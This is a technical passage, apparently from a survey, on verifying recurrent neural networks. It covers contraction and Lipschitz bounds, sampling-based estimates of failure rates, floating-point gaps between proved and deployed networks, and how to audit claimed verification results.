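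The experiments used simple ReLU networks. In the Cart Pole task, a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units met all four limits on the pole's angle, from π/40 to π/10, at every horizon, while one with a single layer of 16 units broke all four. A pole that stays within π/40 also stays within the looser limits, so it makes sense to try the tightest limit first and reuse its invariant for the others.

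In the Pendulum task, a proof had to show that every run swings the pendulum upright within 20 steps, and a refutation had to find a lasso, a run that enters a repeating loop. Bound propagation alone settled none of these checks. The controller with a single layer of ten units did worst. The pendulum's starting position varies, so the reported violations are reliable only if the program required each loop to belong to a single run.

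### Weights that make two runs converge

A different kind of proof compares two runs. Suppose the network starts from two different states and then reads the same inputs. It is contracting if some number λ below 1 satisfies

‖F(s, x) − F(s′, x)‖ ≤ λ·‖s − s′‖

for all states s and s′ and every input x. F is the step function here, and the double bars measure the size of a vector. The distance between the runs then shrinks by at least the factor λ at every step, so the starting state eventually stops mattering.

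For a simple tanh network, it is enough that the recurrent matrix U cannot stretch any vector, which means that its norm ‖U‖ is below 1. Miller and Hardt give a condition for the LSTM. Let F again be the largest possible forget gate, and let ‖U‖∞ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of U. The LSTM is contracting if

- ‖Uⁱ‖∞ and ‖Uᵒ‖∞ are below 1 − F
- ‖Uᵍ‖∞ is at most (1 − F)/4
- ‖Uᶠ‖∞ is below (1 − F)²

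The proof adds up the contributions of every route by which a disturbance reaches the new state. The direct route through the cell passes on at most a fraction F of the disturbance. The other four routes go through the hidden state, and each condition limits one of them to at most (1 − F)/4. For example, the slope of a sigmoid is at most ¼ and the cell value is at most 1/(1 − F), so the route through the forget gate contributes less than ¼ × (1 − F)²/(1 − F) = (1 − F)/4. The total therefore stays below F + (1 − F) = 1.

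Terzi and colleagues keep the gaps in c and h separate, which loses less. Let O be the largest possible output gate and C the largest possible value of tanh(c). After one step,

- gap in c ≤ F·(old gap in c) + α·(old gap in h)
- gap in h ≤ O·F·(old gap in c) + (O·α + ¼·C·‖Uᵒ‖)·(old gap in h)

where α = ¼·‖Uᶠ‖·I·G/(1 − F) + I·‖Uᵍ‖ + ¼·‖Uⁱ‖·G. Both gaps shrink to zero if the 2 × 2 matrix of these four coefficients has no eigenvalue of size 1 or more.

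They also prove a weaker property, input-to-state stability, under the condition

F + O·I·‖Uᵍ‖ < 1

The input-to-state stability condition guarantees that an LSTM's state stays bounded. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, the bound depends on the inputs and the candidate's bias. The condition does not guarantee that two runs with the same inputs but different starting states will converge. It does not restrict the forget gate's recurrent weights, so an LSTM that meets it can still have two stable states and store a bit.

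### Testing the conditions on numbers

In Terzi and colleagues' trained LSTM, O was 0.61 and C was 0.99. The norm of Uᵍ was 0.4, and those of the three gates' recurrent matrices were only 0.01. This gives α ≈ 0.21, and the matrix is approximately

- 0.82 and 0.21 in the first row
- 0.50 and 0.13 in the second

Its largest eigenvalue is 0.95, so the two runs converge. In the long run the gap shrinks by at least 5% per step, which corresponds to a time constant of about 20 steps. Each step covers ten seconds of the reactor's operation, so any difference in the starting state fades with a time constant of a little over three minutes.

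The same network fails Miller and Hardt's condition, which requires ‖Uᵍ‖∞ to be at most 0.045 when F = 0.82. This quantity is the largest absolute row sum of Uᵍ, and for a 7 × 7 matrix with norm 0.4 it is at least 0.15. Failing one of these tests therefore doesn't show that a network is unstable.

The LSTM passed because Terzi and colleagues trained it with a penalty that pushed it towards meeting the condition. It still predicted the reactor well, with errors about 3.5% as large as the output's variation. But with recurrent weights of 0.01, its gates hardly respond to the hidden state. A network trained without such a penalty may be much further from passing.

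Later work loosens or extends the test:

- *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) replaces the single range for the state by a series of smaller and smaller invariant sets. The first set gives the condition of Terzi and colleagues for input-to-state stability, and each later one makes the condition easier to meet. In the reactor model, for instance, no hidden value can exceed 0.61 × 0.99 ≈ 0.60, so a calculation that allows values up to 1 overestimates the gates.
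- *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) uses the condition F + I·‖Uᵍ‖∞ < 1 and lets the cell start anywhere.
- *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extends the conditions for convergence to several layers, and tests them on a model of an electronic braking system.

A GRU condition follows from the same kind of calculation. Let R, Z and G be the largest possible reset gate, update gate and candidate, and let d be the largest difference between any coordinate of the two states. The difference between the new states has three parts:

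- z times the old difference
- 1 − z times the difference between the candidates, which is at most ‖Uᵍ‖∞(R + ¼‖Uʳ‖∞)·d
- the difference between the update gates, at most ¼‖Uᶻ‖∞·d, times the distance between a state and a candidate, at most 1 + G

The sum is always smaller than d if

‖Uᵍ‖∞(R + ¼‖Uʳ‖∞) + ¼(1 + G)‖Uᶻ‖∞/(1 − Z) < 1

Suppose a GRU has ‖Uᵍ‖∞ = 0.8, ‖Uʳ‖∞ = 0.4, ‖Uᶻ‖∞ = 0.1, R = 0.7 and G = 0.9. With Z = 0.8 the left side is 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88, and the GRU passes. With Z = 0.95 the second term rises to 0.95, which brings the left side to 1.59, and the GRU fails. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, note that the GRU conditions published by Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini in 2021 also divide by one minus a bound on the update gate. Such a proof is therefore difficult when the gate can come close to 1, even if it rarely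 does so on real data.

### What a contracting network gives up

When two sequences differ only in their first symbol, a contracting network brings their states closer together with every later step, until no practical output layer can distinguish them. Such a network therefore cannot solve the parity task, where the first symbol affects the answer at every length. It also cannot count exactly or contain a cell that stores a bit indefinitely.

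For a verifier, forgetting is an advantage. Miller and Hardt prove that the state of a contracting network depends almost entirely on the last k inputs. To reproduce it to within ε from those inputs alone, starting at zero, it is enough that

k ≥ ln(B/((1 − λ)·ε)) / ln(1/λ)

where B is the most that a single input can move the state. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 8 steps for λ = 0.5 and 149 steps for λ = 0.95. A claim about all lengths thus becomes a claim about sequences of at most k steps, with a safety margin of ε on the final state. At 8 steps, bound propagation on an LSTM is realistic. At 149 it is far beyond the 14 steps that Ko and colleagues tried on images.

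Miller and Hardt measured what the restriction costs. They trained each network normally, then trained it again while forcing its weights to meet their condition:

| Task (measure) | LSTM, free | LSTM, contracting | Simple network, free | Simple network, contracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next notes in chorales (loss, lower is better) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| labelling words in airline queries (F1, higher is better) | 95.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
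| next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 95.7 | 113.2 | 146.7 | 143.5 |
| next character (bits, lower is better) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Restricting the LSTM to be contracting hurts it most on language, where it loses its whole advantage over the simple network at predicting characters. Some of this loss may come from the tuning, since Miller and Hardt chose the training settings for the unrestricted networks and kept them for the contracting ones. The condition they impose is also stricter than contraction requires, which may explain some of the loss.

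Their free LSTMs also forgot their starting states on real text. Miller and Hardt searched for pairs of states that stay apart when the network reads sequences from the data. Over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words, even the worst pairs they found moved closer together. This search isn't a proof, since unusual inputs might still keep two states apart, but it suggests that the weight conditions reject many networks that behave well in use.

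### How far a changed input can move the state

Contraction also limits the effect of changed inputs. If a small change to one input moves the state by at most L times its size, and the inputs of two runs differ by at most ε at every step, the gap between their states never exceeds L·ε/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.95, this bound is 20·L·ε at any sequence length. A classification is then robust at any length where its score margin exceeds the largest change in the margin that such a gap can cause.

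A number like L is a Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function can magnify a change in its input. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) compute one for a whole network. They unroll the network and use the fact that the slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1 to turn the search for a valid constant into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. Their method also accounts for errors in the starting state, which matter for a controller that restarts its model often.

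The tests used 100 ungated tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, all trained so that ‖U‖ < 1. For one step, the certified constant was less than 1% above the largest magnification that a targeted search found, and for long sequences it was about 30% above. None of ten million random pairs of inputs came close to the worst case on long sequences, so random testing would have made the networks look safer than they are.

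The program computes a separate constant for each sequence length up to 100 steps. The constants level off after about ten steps, but that alone proves nothing about sequences longer than 100 steps. Each constant also applies to the total change in the inputs over the whole sequence. If each of the three inputs may shift by ε at each of 100 steps, the total can reach √300·ε, or about 17ε, and it grows with the length.

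Humphries and Midgley prove a bound that holds at every length and covers cells with very long memories. It applies to selective state-space models such as Mamba, in which each coordinate of the state follows

hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)·vₜ, with aₜ = e^(−κΔₜ)

The rate κ is fixed. The model computes the timescale Δₜ and the target vₜ from its input. Suppose that the timescales of two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every step and their targets by at most η, and that the targets of one run stay between −M and M. If both runs start from the same state in that range, the gap between them never exceeds

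η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

If the targets are equal and lie between −1 and 1, and the timescales differ by at most 10%, the gap stays below 0.2. Humphries and Midgley also construct runs whose gap comes close to 0.095, so no bound based on the same quantities could be much less than half as large.

An earlier analysis by Cao and colleagues measured the difference between the timescales by subtraction, which gives a bound that grows with the sequence length unless the timescale has a lower limit. The ratio of the timescales works better because a cell that forgets very slowly also takes in very little at each step. Changing its timescale by 10% changes aₜ by at most 10% of 1 − aₜ, which is tiny when aₜ is close to 1. The gap therefore follows the same kind of averaging rule as the state itself, and the range up to the bound is an invariant for the pair of runs.

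The theorem does not carry over directly to gated recurrent networks. A GRU averages its old state and its candidate in the same way, but both the gate and the candidate depend on the previous state, so a gap in the state feeds back into ρ and η. An LSTM does not average, because its forget and input gates are separate. The theorem also excludes Mamba-3, which uses complex numbers in its update. To cover the update in Mamba's released code, the theorem needs an upper limit on the timescale.

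For whole blocks of a trained model, the guarantees are still very loose. Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on one day of stock-market order data and extended the bound from single cells to whole blocks. The largest changes the bound allowed were between 300,000 and 3 million times as large as any that gradient attacks found. Most of the excess arises because the bound covers every possible input. For small changes around a given input, a local version of the bound was at most 12.7 times the attack's result.

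## Estimating how often a property fails

When no proof succeeds, sampling can still estimate how often a property fails. One can sample whole input sequences and run the network on them, or sample hidden states directly and check what the network does next. Sampling hidden states can cover states that test runs rarely reach, but it can also include states that the network never enters.

### States that no history produces

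Suppose a GRU with two units controls a robot, and the two units always hold nearly the same value, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The robot drives into an obstacle only if the first unit exceeds the second by more than 1, so it never does. The smallest box around the reachable states is the whole square from −1 to 1, and in one eighth of that square the first unit exceeds the second by more than 1. A worst-case verifier that starts from the box therefore reports a violation, and uniform sampling from the box gives an estimated failure rate of 12.5%, although the true rate is zero.

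A hidden state is feasible if some real history of observations and actions leads to it. A useful measure of how often a property fails is the share of feasible hidden states from which the network violates it. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) estimates this share for agents whose memory is a GRU.

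### Why nobody computes the share exactly

For feed-forward networks, exact measurement is possible but slow. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm that uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains a violation, and then whether it contains an input that satisfies the property. If the region contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks. In a small example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a resolution of 0.01, it finds that 8,951 of 10,201 inputs (87.7%) violate the property.

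Marzari and colleagues also prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula is among the hardest of them. The standard proof that finding a violation is NP-hard turns each solution of the formula into exactly one violating input, so an algorithm that counts violations also counts solutions.

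Marzari and Marchesini extend this hardness result to recurrent networks by considering a single step with a fixed observation. The hidden state is then the only input, and the step is an ordinary feed-forward network. Measuring the set of hidden states that cause a violation is therefore at least as hard as the feed-forward problem, so it is also #P-hard.

Their proof sketch moves from counting points to measuring volume without explaining how, although single points have no volume. This gap is easy to close. First pass each input r through

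2·ReLU(r − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(r − 0.75)

which is 0 for r up to 0.25 and 1 for r from 0.75. Each solution of a formula with n variables then fills a region of volume (1/4)ⁿ, and dividing the total volume by this number gives the number of solutions. The construction uses ReLUs and treats every hidden state as feasible, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard for GRUs in particular. It also concerns only exact answers, and an estimate with a margin of error can be much cheaper.

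### RNN-ProVe step by step

The method, called RNN-ProVe, works as follows:

1. While the agent trains, record its hidden state together with the state of the environment, such as its position on a map. Training includes a lot of exploration, so the records also cover poor but possible behaviour.
2. Train a classifier that takes an environment state and a hidden state and predicts whether the agent could have that hidden state there.
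3. Choose an environment state to check, draw many candidate hidden states at random, and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Give the agent the observation that belongs to the environment state, run it once from each accepted hidden state, and count the undesired actions.

The estimate is the number of undesired actions divided by the number of accepted states.

The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If p is the true share and p̂ the share among N independent samples, then

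P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a total margin of 5 percentage points and 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong on 1% of its test data. They split the remaining 4 points equally between the uncertainty in the classifier's measured error and the sampling in step 4, and give each a failure probability of 0.0005. With ε = 0.02, the formula gives about 10,400 test examples for the classifier and 10,400 accepted hidden states. (The paper prints ln 2000 here, but its result matches the correct value, ln 4000.) Halving ε would quadruple both numbers.

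### Results on GRU agents

Marzari and Marchesini trained agents to cross a grid in which about 20% of the cells are obstacles. An agent sees only the cells next to it, so it has to remember where it has been. The undesired action is one that leads to a collision. They compared RNN-ProVe with sampling without a classifier and with a baseline that adapts Ko and colleagues' linear bounds to measure the share. Both sampling methods drew a million candidates:

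| Grid | GRU units | Linear-bound baseline | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% (223 s) | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% (1,051 s) | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | none within 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. That time must cover only the sampling, because training the classifier took 1,000 passes through its data.

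The best evidence that the filter works comes from the smallest grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible states exactly. The baseline found 1.44% with the exact set and 1.43% with the classifier. On the 8 × 8 grid, the baseline and RNN-ProVe both relied on the classifier, so their agreement tests the sampling but not the filter.

On the largest grid, the margin exceeds the estimate, so the result is compatible with any share from 0 to 3.4%. The classifier's measured error accounts for 1.64 percentage points of the margin, and sampling more hidden states can't reduce that part.

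In a second task, two agents had to push a box together. RNN-ProVe estimated that the worse agent failed to push in 1.18% of its accepted states on a small grid and 1.73% on a larger one, again with error margins larger than the estimates. The task fails if either agent fails, so the pair's failure rate can be higher than the worse agent's. If each agent failed independently 1.73% of the time, the pair would fail 3.4% of the time.

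### Does the guarantee hold?

The theorem behind these margins assumes that the classifier's error on its test data also applies to the states drawn in step 3. Hoeffding's inequality supports this only if the test data and those states come from the same distribution. However, the test data are held-out records from training, and the states are drawn from the whole hidden space.

This difference can matter a great deal. Suppose that only one in 1,000 candidates is feasible, and that the classifier mislabels 1% of feasible states and 1% of infeasible ones. Out of a million candidates, it accepts 990 feasible states and 9,990 infeasible ones. About 91% of the accepted states are infeasible, even though the classifier is 99% accurate.

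The published counts suggest that the classifier accepts many infeasible states in the larger networks, unless the candidates were sampled non-uniformly. Its acceptance rate was nearly constant, at 12.7% of candidates with 4 units, 11.0% with 8 and 12.7% with 12. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible states as a lower-dimensional surface within the hidden space, which uniform samples would almost never hit. Even if feasible states filled half of each unit's range, independently of the other units, their share of the space would fall from 6% with 4 units to 0.02% with 12.

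The classifier may also be trained on hidden states that the finished agent never produces, because the agent's weights keep changing after the early records are made. Replaying the recorded observations and actions through the finished network would fix this.

Another problem is that the theorem covers a different ratio from the one RNN-ProVe reports. The theorem's ratio is the number of violating feasible states divided by the whole hidden space, whereas the reported estimate divides by the accepted states only. On the 4 × 4 grid, 1.42% of the 127,359 accepted states is about 1,800 states, or 0.18% of the million candidates.

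The reported ratio is the more useful one, but it is more sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the whole hidden space and accepts a share a of it, the errors can shift the reported ratio by up to e/a. For the largest grid, this is 1.64%/12.7%, or about 13 percentage points, whereas the theorem allows only 1.64. For the smallest grid, it is about 0.2 points.

The percentages are therefore estimates without a valid guarantee. One can confirm an individual violation by finding a sequence of observations and actions that brings the network to the suspicious hidden state, or close to it, and checking that the undesired action still occurs.

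Even a perfect filter gives equal weight to hidden states that occur constantly and those that almost never occur, so it cannot give the probability of failure in use. Running the finished agent many times in its environment estimates that probability directly. Every hidden state the agent reaches is feasible, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without a classifier. For an LSTM, this also avoids choosing a range for the cell state, which is unbounded.

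### Rare failures

Rare failures need many samples. If a failure has a small probability p, the typical error of an estimate from N runs, relative to p, is about

1/√(Np)

Estimating a failure probability p to within about 10% of its value takes 100/p runs, or 100 million runs for a failure that occurs once in a million. Hoeffding's inequality gives a far larger number because it allows for the largest variance possible for any p.

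Showing only that failures are rarer than some limit ε takes fewer runs than estimating their rate. If N runs contain no failure, the formula used earlier to compare an automaton with a network applies, and N ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε is enough. The test in the LSTM benchmark of Khmelnitsky and colleagues stops at the first violation, so about 15,200 strings without one would have justified the same conclusion as the 16.6 million that their plain sampler allowed.

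Multilevel splitting makes very rare failures easier to measure. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies it to neural networks, using a score that rises as an input gets closer to a failure. The method sets a series of increasing thresholds and writes the failure probability as a product:

P(failure) = P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2, given level 1) × …

A one-in-a-million failure might be split into six levels, each with a probability of about 0.1. The inputs that pass one level become the starting points for the next. The method makes small random changes to them and keeps only the new inputs that are still above the threshold. If all samples were independent, about 5,400 per level, or 32,400 in total, would give a relative error of 10%. They are not quite independent, so the real number is higher.

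According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), the relative variance of an adaptive version grows with log(1/p), where p is the failure probability, and that of plain sampling grows with 1/p. If p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the relative variance doubles for the adaptive version but increases 1,000-fold for plain sampling.

For a robustness claim about an LSTM, the score could be the rival class's output minus the correct class's output. Splitting works less well when the score doesn't rise as inputs get closer to a failure, for example if a network wrongly accepts one string but confidently rejects all similar ones.

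### Properties that involve time

Sampling easily handles temporal properties with a fixed horizon, because each run either satisfies or violates the property. The number of runs to sample, given by Hoeffding's bound, depends only on the margin and the confidence, not on how complicated the property is or how many runs are possible.

Vengertsev and Sherman (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Network Properties and Their Verification with Monte Carlo Techniques*, tested two networks that predict the next character of a text and concluded that neither satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. For properties of single states, sampling a small fraction of the model was enough, but temporal properties required up to 20% of its computations. This percentage is a poor guide to other networks, because the same number of runs gives an equally accurate estimate whatever share of the possible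 runs it represents. For example, about 10,400 runs are 20% of 52,000 possible runs but a negligible share of a billion.

In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) combine sampling with exact geometry. The user writes one temporal formula for the allowed inputs and another for the desired outputs. For simple ReLU networks and a fixed sequence length, each formula describes a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides). The method carries the input polyhedra forward through the network, replacing complicated ones with simpler ones that enclose them. It then samples points from a box around the final set and calculates backwards from each point to check whether an allowed input produces it. RNN-ProVe uses a classifier for this check.

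The tests used small networks with random weights and sequences of three to six steps. One claim, that the network chooses the second class whenever its three inputs never decrease, held for 17.4% of the outputs. Another, that one class's score falls at every step if the second input is at most 0, held for 69.4%. Each check took less than half a second.

These percentages are shares of the output volume, which can differ widely from shares of the inputs. Suppose a network maps inputs from 0 to 0.9 evenly onto outputs from 0 to 0.09, and inputs from 0.9 to 1 onto outputs from 0.09 to 1. The claim that the output is at most 0.09 then holds for 90% of inputs but only 9% of the output range. Inputs that a ReLU maps to a single point add nothing to the output volume. Sampling the inputs is therefore a better way to estimate how often a claim fails. Liang and colleagues leave other activation functions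 and types of recurrent network to later work, and LSTMs would pose the same problem for this method as they do for star sets.

If a network generates text, its output probabilities can replace much of the sampling. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) follows the possible continuations step by step, drops the unlikely ones, builds a Markov chain from the rest, and bounds the resulting error. For example, if the strings found to violate a property have a total probability of 1.2% and the dropped branches 0.5%, the violation rate lies between 1.2% and 1.7%. The approach is not specific to gated networks, but an LSTM that predicts the next symbol supplies the same kind of probabilities.

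## Judging whether a verification result holds

When a developer claims to have verified an LSTM or GRU, it helps to check the network that actually runs, the set of inputs, whether other people can confirm the result, and how the developer counted successes.

### Is the proved network the deployed one?

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so its output depends on the number format and the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 and 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries choose the order for speed, and it can change with the processor or the number of inputs processed at once.

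Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), the verifier PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its range contains the exact result. However, the deployed network also rounds, and its result may still fall outside that range. PyRAT offers this mode only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

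Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this gap to produce misclassifications. They darkened images until a complete verifier only just declared them robust. They then took the permitted change that came closest to causing a misclassification and made small random adjustments to it until the running network misclassified the image. They tried 64 images on five PyTorch implementations of the same calculation and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

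Looser proofs leave some room for rounding errors. A bound-propagation method certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether such slack is enough, using a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and whose code has been proved correct. Murray found false certificates only for total changes of up to about 0.000002 on ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, and up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. The search found none at the sizes people normally certify, 0.141 to 0.3.

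The result was different when Murray tampered with the weights. Adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer barely changed the network in real arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. For 24 of 9,549 certified digit images, the search then found a permitted change that altered the network's answer. For small colour photographs, it refuted 7.9% of the certificates.

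Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built backdoors into an image classifier by making its answers depend on hidden sums like the one above. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on the order of addition. Bound propagation can avoid such errors if the deployed network adds in a fixed, known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding.

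Another approach is to verify the program code itself, which specifies many of these details. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. Sigmoid and tanh add another difficulty because their rounding depends on the mathematical library. Murray's method for bounding rounding errors excludes both functions, so it does not cover LSTMs or GRUs.

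### Rounding over many steps

In a recurrent network, each step's rounding error enters the next step through the state. Contraction limits the accumulated error, as it does for changed inputs. If rounding moves the state of a contracting network by at most δ per step, the rounded state stays within δ/(1 − λ) of the exact one. For λ = 0.999 this limit is 1,000δ, so rounding matters more when the network has a long memory. Without contraction there may be no useful limit. If a disturbance grew by 25% at every step, an error of 2⁻²⁴ would reach 1 after about 75 steps.

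The errors can also stay small. *Recurrent Neural Networks Hardware Implementation on FPGA* (2015) describes a text-generating LSTM on a chip that used 16-bit numbers with 8 bits after the binary point. The cell state differed from the original software's by 3.9% on average and the hidden state by 2.8%, and the errors did not accumulate. This would happen in a network where the influence of earlier states fades, but an average over one run does not bound the worst-case error.

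When a gate is nearly saturated, a small rounding error can change the network's behaviour. In the chip's format, neighbouring numbers are 1/256 apart, so a forget gate with a pre-activation of 7, whose value is 0.9991, rounds to 1. In real arithmetic, a stored value with no new input halves in about 760 steps, but on such a chip it would never fade. A proof that an alarm always clears could therefore be correct for the original network and false for the device. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gate rounds to 1 only at pre-activations of about 17 or more.

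Running the verified and deployed versions of a network on the same long sequences can reveal differences in their states and scores. The proof is in doubt if the scores differ by about as much as the margins it guarantees, or if the deployed scores change with batch size. Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for a slightly larger ε is not a reliable remedy, because rounding can shift the true robustness limit by more than the increase in ε. They suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough for every implementation to round to the same result, and verifying that network instead.

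### Does the input set mean anything?

The same word, "robust", covers very different changes to the input:

| Data | Permitted change | What it amounts to | Preparation of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| images read in slices | 0.01 per pixel | two of 255 grey levels | none |
| recorded speech | −90 dB | at most one step of 16-bit audio | inside the proof |
| sentences | a box around generated variants | those variants, plus points that match no sentence | outside the proof |

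For images, the first question is how many slices may change. Ryou and colleagues tested changes to a single slice to compare their verifier with an older one, but considered it more natural to let the whole image change. If an image is split into seven slices, a proof for one slice covers changes to only 112 of its 784 pixels.

For speech, they measure the change in decibels as

20 · log₁₀(largest change / largest sample)

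At −90 dB, the largest permitted change is about 1/31,600 of the recording's peak. In 16-bit audio, one step is 1/32,768 of the loudest possible sample. At −100 dB, the largest permitted change is smaller than one step, so the set contains no other 16-bit recording. The certified shares for spoken commands at −100 dB are therefore not evidence of robustness to background noise.

A proof is harder to interpret if it leaves out the conversion from audio to frequency strengths, which Ryou and colleagues include in theirs. The network receives the logarithms of these strengths, so a fixed ε allows the same percentage change in a loud frequency as in a nearly silent one. In the nearly silent one, even a tiny amount of noise can exceed that limit.

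Ladner and colleagues describe the table's sentence example, safeNLP, as a benchmark from the annual verifier competition. Its developers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They turned every variant into a vector of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around these vectors. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, in which case a proof for the box does not cover it. The benchmark's networks are feed-forward, but the same problem can arise with an LSTM that reads word vectors. If the box around each word's vector contains no other word's vector, a proof for those boxes covers no word substitution.

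### Can others check the verdict?

Others can replay a reported violation on an LSTM only if the developer supplies the whole input sequence and the starting values of the hidden state h and the cell state c. If the network gives the correct answer on replay, the reported violation does not hold.

Borderline counterexamples need a strict rule. Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs broke the limits by a tiny amount, so one verifier could prove a claim while another refuted a slightly looser version, and both could count as right. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it in one fixed software version. If the output fell short of violating the claim by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still got its points, but its counterexample could not count against another verifier's proof.

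No single run can confirm a proof. A proof certificate would help. This is a record that a small, simple program can check without repeating the search. For an invariant, the record would contain the set of states and the argument that one step cannot leave the set. For bound propagation on an LSTM, it could list each bounding plane, and the checker would confirm that the plane lies on the correct side of the surface it bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate guards against programming errors, but not against proving the wrong thing. For example, Murray's false certificates came from a program that was correct for real arithmetic.

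Until certificates are common, a second verifier is the best check, and errors are frequent enough to justify using one. Eight of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one.

Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence when they share little code. The entrant SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so an error in that library could affect both. Writing a separate verifier takes less work than it used to. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had no incorrect results in the main track.

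A high ranking in VNN-COMP is weak evidence about a verifier's LSTM code. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 30, but its report describes none with recurrent networks. Even the benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor sequences uses convolutional networks.

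Developers can instead test a verifier on small LSTMs with known answers. For the one-unit example in the first section, any verifier that proves the new cell value stays below 2.2 has an error.

### What is the percentage a percentage of?

At −90 dB, Ryou and colleagues certified 86% of the first 100 spoken-digit recordings that the network classified correctly. The network classified 83.6% of all recordings correctly, so the share both classified correctly and certified is about 72%. If those 100 recordings are treated as a random sample, the 86% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Ryou and colleagues compared their verifier with the older one on only ten images.

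Timeouts can even hide which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for two image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

If every timed-out image were robust, the standard network would reach 72.6% and the wider one 74.6%. Leaving timeouts out of the percentage would hide this uncertainty.

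Developers may also select the test inputs. For one competition benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed images on which an attack could succeed and images that simple bounds could certify. This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but the percentage of the remaining images that a verifier certifies does not measure the network's performance on ordinary images.

Finally, the result depends on the training method. Certified training, described earlier, can greatly raise the certified share. The guarantee is valid, but only for a network trained this way, so a claim should also report that network's accuracy on unchanged inputs. A high certified share without this figure is a warning sign.

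### An audit with numbers

Suppose a supplier claims that an LSTM for spoken commands is "verified robust for 91% of recordings at −80 dB". The example is invented, but each problem with the claim has appeared above.

The supplier verified a 32-bit version, while the product uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers. A reviewer runs both versions on 1,000 recordings and finds that no score differs by more than 0.03, so the difference between two scores can change by up to 0.06. Of the 164 proofs, 41 guarantee a margin smaller than 0.06.

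The proofs start from the sound wave, so the input set is clear. At −80 dB, each sample of a 16-bit recording may change by at most three steps out of 32,768. The claim therefore covers very faint disturbances but not background noise in a noisy room.

A second verifier with separate code confirms 150 of the 164 proofs and returns "unknown" for the rest. The reviewer then attacks the product and finds permitted changes that alter the answer for three of the 41 recordings with small margins. The second verifier had confirmed the proofs for all three because, like the first, it checked the 32-bit version rather than the product.

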